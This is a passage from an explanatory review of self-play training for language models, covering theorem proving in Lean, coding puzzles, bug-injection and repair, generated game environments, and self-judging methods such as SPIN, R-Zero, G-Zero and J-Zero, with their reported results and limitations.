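R_C is the share of problems solved at least once after C attempts, and R₀ is the share at the start. C_mid is the number of attempts after which the solver has made half of its eventual progress, and B controls how quickly R_C approaches its limit A.

The new method had a fitted limit 7 per cent higher than that of reinforcement learning on the original problems alone, and passed the older method's limit in fewer than 80 rounds. It also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that the older method had never solved, although it had twice as many attempts.

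Relating each new problem to an unsolved one seems to have mattered more than the guide. Without either, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With related problems but no guide, the fitted limit was 65.5 per cent, and adding the guide raised it only to 67.1. The estimate changed by about as much when the team left out the last 30 per cent of the data. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout training, so the guide probably helped a little.

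A proposer that never trained, like the one in AlphaProof, was better than no proposer but worse than one that learned. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the untrained proposer wrote.

The proposer also depends on variety in the solver's proofs. With one common training method, the solver began writing almost the same proof every time, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer receives no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The team avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

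Bailey and colleagues say that nothing limits, in principle, how much self-play can learn. But their fitted curve levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved, even with unlimited attempts. Some of those problems may be impossible to solve because of mistakes in translating them into Lean.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a model with 671 billion parameters. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem and did not train on them. The smaller one trained on them for about 200 rounds, making around 1,600 attempts at each, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The comparison shows that a small model can solve many hard problems if it practises on them long enough, but it does not show that the smaller model became better at mathematics than the larger one.

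### When the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that a proposer and solver can make steady progress if theorems are connected in the right way. They treat theorems as points in a graph, where two theorems are neighbours if any solver of the given type has nearly the same chance of proving one as the other. In the simplest version, the proposer moves from each theorem to a random neighbour.

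The condition is that for some fixed number κ, every finite set A of theorems satisfies

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

where |∂A| is the number of links from A to theorems outside it, and deg(A) is the total number of neighbours of the theorems in A, counted separately for each theorem. However many theorems the solver can prove, a substantial share of the links must lead to new ones.

Suppose the graph is a tree, with three neighbours for every theorem and no loops. A connected set of 10 theorems has deg(A) = 30 and 12 links to the outside. A connected set of 1,000 has deg(A) = 3,000 and 1,002 such links. The condition holds with κ = 3, whatever the size of the set. If the theorems instead form a single line, a stretch of 10 or 1,000 theorems has two links to the outside, one at each end. No κ works for every length, so the condition fails.

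The result also assumes that the proposer can find neighbours efficiently and that the solver generalises well from the theorems it trains on. Under these assumptions, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if its training error stays below 1/(2κ²), about 5.6 per cent for κ = 3.

The proof assumes this condition, so it is uncertain whether real mathematics meets it. Chen and Li also point out that exponential growth might mean very little, because a solver could keep adding slightly more complicated sums to the theorems it has proved. They therefore propose also counting the theorems within a few links of one that the solver can prove. By this measure, six theorems spread over two areas can score higher than six in a single area, and they design a proposer that favours such variety.

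### New mathematics in 2026

AI systems have recently solved problems that no person had solved, and researchers increasingly use Lean to check the results. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes two papers on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The first concerns a problem that had been open since 1980. DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses a Gemini model, solved its main case. It was one of four Erdős problems that DeepMind reported solving autonomously in December 2025. The second paper is based on a method suggested by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which settled several conjectures at once. The LeanMarathon system then produced complete Lean proofs of all seven main theorems in both papers.

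*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* credits AxiomProver with solving and formalising Fel's conjecture, a research problem in algebra. It also describes how another system, Gauss, verified the solution of the sphere-packing problem in dimensions 8 and 24 in about 200,000 lines of Lean. The theorems and proofs that Gauss checked came from people.

In 2026 OpenAI also released a collection of mathematical manuscripts and Lean formalisations produced by one of its models. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites this collection and OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician still needs to check the argument for any result without a Lean proof, and when there is one, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

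None of this is good evidence for self-play unless the developers have published how they trained the system. Aletheia, GPT-5.4 Pro and the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts may have learned from problems they set themselves or from problems written by people, and we can't tell which from their results alone.

*OEIS Open* (2026) describes a DeepMind agent that works on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises proof outlines, and it can call AlphaProof, whose training is public, to fill individual gaps. AlphaZero-style training therefore contributed to the proofs in which AlphaProof filled a gap. But Gemini supplied the outlines, and AlphaProof had learned from human problems and proofs.

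### How formal mathematics compares with Go

Lean meets the first of the five conditions that make Go suitable for self-play, an exact simulator that takes little compute, though checking a proof in Lean takes more compute than updating a Go board. Bailey's team used up to 64 GPUs to write proofs and up to 128 machines, each running 33 processor threads, to check them. A single check could take as long as 200 seconds.

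Lean also checks proofs without a judge, but it doesn't check whether a formal statement is a faithful translation. Bailey's team started with 5,000 machine-translated problems, after removing those that another program could disprove. They then used the language model GPT-5 mini to identify impossible ones, and it rejected a third. Some of these rejections may have been wrong, but translation is clearly a serious source of error. A statement with contradictory assumptions is even worse, because Lean will accept a proof of it even though the proof establishes nothing useful.

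Finding tasks of the right difficulty takes much more work in formal mathematics than in Go, where self-play provides an equally strong opponent. STP and Self-Guided Self-Play had to train a proposer to generate such tasks, and these proposers needed filters or a guide.

Self-play requires search to improve the policy, which it does as long as some attempts succeed. AlphaProof searches through tactics, while STP and Self-Guided Self-Play generate many complete proofs and train on those that Lean accepts. A theorem with one success in 19,000 attempts provides little training signal for either approach, which is why intermediate problems are so important.

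The requirement that formal mathematics meets least well is that the score should be the goal itself. Winning is the whole purpose in Go, but proving a theorem is only worthwhile if the theorem is. Lean accepts a correct proof of a disguised version of e = e just as it accepts one of a deep result.

In the more successful systems, people largely made that choice. AlphaProof trained on problems that people had written, and the Erdős problems were well known before any program attempted them. Even the guide in Bailey's system reflects human taste, because the team looked for flaws in the problems it approved and rewrote its instructions to penalise them. The guide did not learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a guide that can learn which intermediate results are useful.

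## Self-play in programming and other simulated tasks

A computer can check a program almost as mechanically as Lean checks a proof, by running it. But each run gives the output for only one input, whereas a Lean proof can establish that a statement holds for every number.

### What running a program checks

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the test is that [3, 7, 5] should give 7. A function that always returns the second number passes. More tests would catch this error, but no finite set of tests covers every list.

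A program can also pass every test and still be useless to the person who asked for it, because a test suite covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. It may not include an empty list, for example, because nobody thought of that case.

### Absolute Zero

One way around this is to set puzzles whose answer is simply what a program does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to write such puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle starts from a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i), which Python computes. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The model then has to work out a missing part:

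- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 12.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives 12 counts, so [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3].
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests this program on pairs that the model hasn't seen.

The software discards a puzzle if its program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs when run twice.

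The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, or 0 when s is 0 or 1. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for a puzzle that the solver solves in only one of its attempts, although Zhao and colleagues say the formula favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

The table compares the result with models trained on problems people had collected. All are 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, but they started from different versions: a general one, one specialised in code and one already trained to follow instructions.

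| Model | Starting version | Collected problems | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Code | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Code | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| ORZ | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Instructions | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | Code | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

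Absolute Zero had the best average score and a tiny lead in coding, but the best maths model was well ahead of it in maths. Its overall lead also depended on starting from the code version of the base model. When it started from the general version, as ORZ did, it scored lower than ORZ in both subjects. The experiment shows that puzzles a model generates for itself can be nearly as useful as collected ones.

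The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the problems used in this last stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Training on Python puzzles rather than maths exercises still raised the maths score by 15 points, probably by helping the model use mathematics it had learned in pretraining. The gain depended heavily on the starting model. The average score rose by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, but by only 3.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

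Training the proposer made only a small difference. When Zhao's team trained only the solver, the general version's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4.

### Why the loops stall

Proposers in theorem proving can drift towards cluttered statements that teach the solver little, and coding puzzles have a similar problem. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such self-play loops stall because they keep producing data without adding to what the model can learn.

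To test this, they ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds and estimated the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of the puzzles in each round. In abduction, the solver's average reward on its own puzzles rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but the puzzles did not get steadily richer. Their estimated learnable structure started at 49,000 bits, reached 183,000 in the eighth round and was back at 49,000 in the ninth.

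The size of these swings is hard to interpret. In induction, the estimate was about 76,000 bits in five rounds and between 459,000 and 474,000 in the other four. The method trains a model on the puzzles for several passes and takes the estimate from the pass that gives the shortest total description. A small change in the puzzles might change which pass that is and make the estimate jump. Liu and colleagues note that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that learnable structure is not necessarily useful for a given task.

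They propose three remedies:

- Keep the roles in step. Setting and checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can train a solver that is better than its own proposer. The proposer and checker then have to improve too, or the solver runs out of useful problems.
- Let capacity grow. A model of fixed size that may reason only for a fixed length eventually can't absorb richer material. It needs more parameters or more time to reason.
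- Look for outside information. The proposer should use the solver's failures to decide which documents to fetch, then build new problems from them.

The paper argues for these remedies but does not test a system that combines them.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive argument for the third. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have learned from building large pieces of software.

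### Breaking and repairing real software

Wei's team therefore gave their model real software projects. In one role, the model explores a project, finds out how to run its tests and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. In its other role, it is given the missing tests as a description of what the software should do and has to repair the code until they pass.

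Before a bug enters training, software checks that it makes working tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. The reward for a bug that passes these checks depends on the share s of repair attempts that succeed:

- 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and others fail
- −0.8 if all succeed or all fail

A bug that fails the checks receives a reward of −1. When a repair attempt fails, the broken code can serve as a new bug, which is closer to how programmers make mistakes.

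The starting model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a comparison model that trained on the same projects with the same settings but used problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play model had not practised, so its skill carried over to a different kind of instruction.

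This is stronger evidence for self-play than Absolute Zero's results, because both models had the same starting point and the same projects. But self-play replaced only the human-written exercises. People had still written the software projects, usually along with the tests that the model learned to run and weaken.

The instructions for making bugs also mattered. When Wei's team just asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Rewarding bugs of the right difficulty was hardly better than rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate gives the model too little information about how to write a better bug. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than continuing to make new ones.

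*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play can drift towards unrealistic bugs, because tests can confirm that a bug breaks the software but not that a programmer might have made it. The paper's method adds a small collection of reference bugs. The generator gets a higher reward for bugs that resemble them, and the repairer also practises on the reference bugs themselves. Compared with ordinary self-play, this raised the average share of bugs repaired by 7 percentage points, a relative increase of 24 per cent. The gain was 11 points on bugs written by language models but only 3.4 on bugs that originated with people.

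### Games and generated worlds

Text games have an opponent, unlike programming puzzles. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models that played noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent improves with the player, as in Go. According to the paper, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the poker game alone improved its results by 8.6 per cent in maths and 8.4 per cent in general reasoning. That was more than it gained from imitating 25,000 expert games.

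Researchers train language models on poker to improve their other abilities, such as maths. The score measures only success at poker, so any benefit in maths depends on habits that happen to be useful in both, like working through cases. Some of the improvement might also come from simpler lessons, such as finishing an answer in the required format.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have a language model write the games as well. In its designer role, the model writes a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to each action and awards points. It then plays in the environment it has written. The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward is

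(average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

If the hint raises the average from 0.30 to 0.65, the difference is 0.35. The difference is near zero when the game is too easy for the player to need the hint or too hard for the hint to help. It has a weight of 40 per cent in the designer's reward. The rest favours games that the player wins about half the time.

The table shows the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight maths, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks, none of which it trained on.

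| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed games, written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed collection built by people (RLVE) | 53.0 |
| Fixed games, written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5 |

SPADE gained about 13 points on average on the four sets of automatically generated puzzles, but only 3 on the four maths, science and coding tests. When Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the system, they reported each version's results from the point in training where its benchmark average was highest. This inflates every version's scores, because they chose that point using the same tests.

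SPADE gives the designer a fresh sample of web pages and textbooks each round, which kept the games from becoming repetitive. Without these documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. This supports the case for outside information, although SPADE doesn't choose the documents according to what the player can't do.

SPADE also generated practice tasks with simulated software tools. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 before training and 75.9 after it on ACEBench-Agent, which tests multi-step tool use. These two scores are directly comparable only with each other, because the scores for rival systems come from other papers with different training and test procedures.

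*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses environments that people have already built: ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks; and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. A proposer that only reads a description of an environment can easily set an impossible task, such as fetching an apple from a kitchen that has none. Explorer-Zero's proposer first explores the environment, then carries out its proposed task. The software saves the final state, and a solver succeeds if it reaches a matching one.

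The proposer also marks intermediate steps, such as finding the apple before putting it in the fridge. A solver that doesn't finish the task still earns part of the reward for the steps it completes.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The AppWorld results are for a model with 30 billion parameters, and the others are for models with 4 billion. Self-Challenging is an earlier method in which a proposer that doesn't learn writes both the tasks and the programs that check them.

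| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero also did better than R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common result as correct. Training on human-written tasks still worked better than self-play in all three environments, and using both worked best. However, the combined version had 200 steps of self-play before the same 150 steps on human-written tasks, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

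### Sampling in place of tree search

AlphaGo Zero compared possible moves in each position and trained on the result. Most language models instead learn from a checker's scores for several complete answers to the same problem.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For answer i in a group, it calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of the words in the correct answers and lowers the probability of the words in the wrong ones. Every word in an answer gets the same credit, even if the answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, produced a separate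 target for every move.

The method learns nothing from a group in which all the answers get the same reward. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of such a group of G answers is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer independently has a probability p of being correct, the chance that all eight answers fail is less than 1 per cent when p is 0.5 but about 85 per cent when p is 0.02. The model therefore has to write more answers, on average, to solve a harder problem.

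Explorer-Zero's rewards for intermediate steps reduce this waste. If all eight attempts fail, but each is equally likely to have completed one step or two, the chance that all eight earn the same reward is again below 1 per cent, so the model can still learn which attempts got further. Without intermediate steps, the share of tasks completed fell from 84 to 66 per cent in ALFWorld and from 60 to 46 per cent in AppWorld. Removing the steps changed the proposer's tasks as well as the solver's rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

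DeepSeek tried tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but gave it up. The developers split answers into steps, searched for good answers using Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value network, and trained on the results. According to their paper, there are vastly more ways to continue a text than there are moves in chess, and when they limited the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre ones. The search also relied on the value network to score unfinished answers, and it was hard to train the network to do this reliably. They concluded that tree search could help a finished model answer questions, but that improving a model through repeated search remained difficult.

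Other researchers had more success where they could check individual steps. *rStar-Math*, a Microsoft paper from the same month, had the model write Python code for each step of a solution and kept only steps whose code ran. Over four rounds of search and training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard maths test rose from 58.8 to 90 per cent. The model also used search during the test. AlphaProof's tree search uses Lean, which provides an even better check. *DeepSearch* (2025) later added tree search to the training of a small maths model and reported better results than longer ordinary training, with less than a fifth of the computation. Tree search can work for language models, but sampling complete answers is simpler and doesn't need a reliable way to judge unfinished ones.

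### Does this training go beyond the pretrained model?

Training a model on its own sampled answers can reinforce only answers that it already sometimes produces. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

They usually examine this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

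pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct. One answer chosen at random is correct 2 per cent of the time. Among 50 answers, both correct ones are missing with probability 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25 per cent, so pass@50 is about 75 per cent.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@50. For example, on a test of two problems, the original model might get each problem right in 2 of 100 answers. After training, it might get one right in 90 of 100 answers and the other in none. Its average pass@1 would rise from 2 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@50 would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

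Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). In maths, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' successful answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mainly make models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

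With many attempts, a model can also get a maths answer right by luck or through faulty reasoning. Yue's team therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand, and found that the original models did solve hard problems with sound reasoning. The study covers only the trained models available at the time, so it can't show what longer or more varied training would do.

*ProRL* (2025) responds to this conclusion. Researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. On some maths benchmarks, though, pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell, as Yue's team had found.

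The study shows that the pattern Yue found is not universal. But its starting model was not purely pretrained, because it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Repeated failures also can't prove that a model was unable to solve a problem. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 97 per cent of the time.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the original models saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 when the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not when the practice problems were already familiar or far too hard. This helps explain both earlier results, though findings from small models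 on artificial problems may not hold for large language models.

The 2026 self-play experiments add only indirect evidence. Explorer-Zero's success rates are averages over individual attempts, so they show the model became more reliable but don't establish that it can do tasks the original model never could. Its rewards for intermediate steps offer a way to learn from a task before completing it, which ordinary pass-or-fail training can't do.

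In theorem proving, Bailey's team counted every problem that their model solved at least once, so their results are closer to pass@k at a large k. The problems that only self-play solved are the best sign so far that a model can extend what it is able to solve by setting its own problems. But self-play had more attempts, and the team compared it with another trained model, so it is unknown how many of those problems the original model would have solved with the same number of attempts.

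## Self-play on language tasks with no mechanical checker

Lean can check a proof and Python can run a program, but neither can check whether advice, an essay, or an explanation of why a war began is good. People ask language models for all three, so researchers have looked for a substitute for a mechanical checker.

### What advice, essays and history lack

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse. To treat the question like a Go position, a program would have to play out the next few years once for each choice. No simulator covers the person's health, family and future employers, and the person will live through only one of the choices. To judge an essay this way, the program would have to simulate its readers. A historian can't rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo.

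A language model can simulate a reader's response or the consequences of a decision. But if it trains by giving advice to simulated people, it gets no data on what would really have happened. MuZero also relied on a learned model, but real games kept correcting it.

These tasks also have no rules that determine a score, so someone has to judge each answer. The judge can approve a bad answer, such as advice that sounds wise but turns out badly, or an explanation that is persuasive but false.

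A model can write any number of questions, but only the judge's scores show whether they are of the right difficulty. Search also depends on the judge. Suppose a model writes eight answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer will score 2.0 points above average but be only 1.0 better, so half of the apparent improvement is the judge's error. If the model then trains on the chosen answers, it can also learn to produce whatever causes the errors, such as a confident tone.

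A historical explanation may depend on which minister had read which telegram. A model can't deduce this from general principles, so the information has to come from an archive.

### Telling the model's answers from human ones

One substitute for a score is a collection of good answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. For each question, SPIN compares an answer y from the collection with an answer y′ from the model's previous version, pₜ. The new version p trains to raise the probability of y relative to that of y′, by reducing the average of

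ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = λ[log p(y)/pₜ(y) − log p(y′)/pₜ(y′)]

The constant λ controls how strongly the model responds. In the next round, the new version supplies the answers to beat.

This resembles a game against an earlier self, but it has a fixed end point. Suppose pₜ produces answers with the same probabilities as the people in the collection. Then y and y′ come from the same distribution, so any value of z is as likely as −z. The average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is never less than ℓ(0), which is 0.69. For z = 1, it is (0.31 + 1.31)/2 = 0.81. A new version identical to the old one has z = 0 for every pair, so its loss is already at the minimum and training leaves it unchanged. If pₜ differs from the collection, some answers are more common in the collection than in the model's output, and raising their probability reduces the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,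 training stops changing the model only when the model matches the data.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2. In this experiment the model learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's models, so the training optimum was to behave like a chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits what the model can achieve. Sampling at a low temperature might still make a model better than its average source, as it did for the models that imitated chess players.

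### Models that judge themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the fixed target in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, wrote several answers to each question and scored each one out of five. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

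A GPT-4 judge preferred the first version's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 per cent of the time, and the third version's 20.4 per cent of the time. The model's rankings of answers also matched people's slightly more often. But the average answer grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,550, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so length may explain some of the rise in win rate.

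Nothing in the loop corrects such a preference. If the model slightly overrates long answers, the pairs it labels teach it to write longer ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as the reason for not letting a judge label its own training data.

### Majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement in place of a judge. A proposer writes maths problems, the solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

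1 − 2|s − ½|

before penalties for repetition. A problem that splits the solver's answers evenly earns 1, and one on which 90 per cent agree earns 0.2.

After three rounds, the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had risen by 6.5 points, but the labels had become less accurate. When the researchers checked them with GPT-4o, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. The reward contributes to this decline because the proposer is rewarded for problems that divide the solver's answers, which makes the majority vote less reliable. In the longer comparison by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero's results peaked in the second round and then fell.

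As in chess, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. Voting also works only when separate answers can match. Two solvers can both write 42, but two good essays on the causes of the First World War will have almost no sentences in common.

### Hints in place of a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to do without both votes and judges. Their proposer writes a request, such as one for a resignation letter, together with a short hint for answering it well. The solver answers once without the hint. The software then measures how much less likely the solver would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint. For an answer a of T tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question q with hint h, the measure is

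δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q, earlier tokens) − log π(aₜ | q, h, earlier tokens)]

where π is the solver's policy. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the solver gave each a probability of 0.5. If the hint lowers the first to 0.25 and leaves the second alone, δ is (0.69 + 0)/2, or about 0.35. A useless hint leaves δ near zero, and so does a hint for a question that the solver already answers well.

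The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for hints longer than 200 characters and for repeated questions. The solver answers each question with and without the hint, and DPO then trains it to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. This should teach it to write such answers without the hint.

δ doesn't measure whether the hint was right. A misleading hint can also make the solver abandon its first answer, and the solver would then learn to prefer a worse one. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the solver ends up from the best possible policy, but the limit includes a term for wrongly labelled pairs, so misleading hints weaken the guarantee. They also discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give away the answer. This filter raised the average after one round only slightly, from 34.65 to 34.96.

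The table shows some of the results after two rounds. The chat score is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. AIME 2025 is a maths competition.

| Model and training | Chat | AIME 2025 | Average of seven measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 8.94 | 7.19 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 8.04 | 13.34 | 32.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, G-Zero | 8.47 | 12.40 | 35.43 |
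| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 24.12 | 0.42 | 42.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Zero | 21.74 | 0.34 | 40.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, G-Zero | 27.86 | 0.63 | 43.90 |

More than 70 per cent of the first round's training pairs for the Qwen model were advice, writing and other requests outside maths, coding and explanation. Yet the model improved at maths and got slightly worse at chat. Huang and colleagues think it learned to organise its answers better, which also helped with maths. If so, the method improved a useful general habit, but this is weak evidence that the model learned to give better advice. The Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, did improve at chat.

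### Training the judge as well

When the judge is fixed, the solver eventually writes answers that the judge can no longer tell apart. J-Zero trains the judge along with the proposer and solver to avoid this limit.

The proposer earns more the lower the judge scores the solver's answers, and loses reward for repeating itself. The solver trains to raise its score, on the tasks where its answers varied most in quality according to the judge. The judge then trains on pairs of answers y⁺ and y⁻, of which the first is supposed to be better, by reducing the average of

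−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

Here J is the judge's score for an answer to task x, and σ converts the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better answer scores 2 points higher.

So that the judge doesn't have to label the pairs itself, the labels depend on how the system produced the answers:

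- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer that the system assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked both assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. The solver's answer won 87.9 per cent of the decided comparisons in the first round but only about 66 per cent later, as the tasks became harder for both. The assembled answer won 21.1 per cent in the first round and didn't win a majority until the fourth, though it later won 70 to 80 per cent. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, so only about 55 per cent of its first-round labels agreed with the outside judge, barely better than chance.

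The system improved anyway. The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One column covers maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests, and the other covers chat and creative writing.

| Training | Tasks with a checkable answer | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
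| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while the version with a fixed judge stopped improving after about three. The trained judge also improved on an independent test of judging. On the hardest pairs, where the better answer is the plainer one, its accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because the self-rewarding model lacked a judge that learns to choose the better answer over the more polished one.

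The "zero data" in the paper's title needs the same qualification as Absolute Zero's. The judge started as an existing reward model, trained on a large collection of preferences that people and AI systems had put together. The fixed version of this judge accounts for 6.8 of the 11.2 points gained on open-ended tasks, so most of the gain came from what the judge had learned before self-play began.

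The gains also depended on the starting model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions, J-Zero raised the open-ended average only from 16.97 to 17.32. The run was also short, at ten rounds of 15 solver training steps each, so the experiment can't show whether the judge would stay useful for much longer.

Other language models scored the open-ended tests, and the results vary with the set-up. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a chat test from 8.9 to 8.0, while Chu and colleagues found that it raised the same model's score on the same test from 12.9 to 18.4. The two teams used different judge models, which may explain the opposite results, but their training runs may have differed too.

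### Questions from documents

Like SPADE's designer, the proposer in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses text from outside the model. It takes a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the document. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the one from the document, and the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time. Liu and colleagues report average gains of 8.9 per cent in maths and 9.8 per cent in general reasoning across several models.

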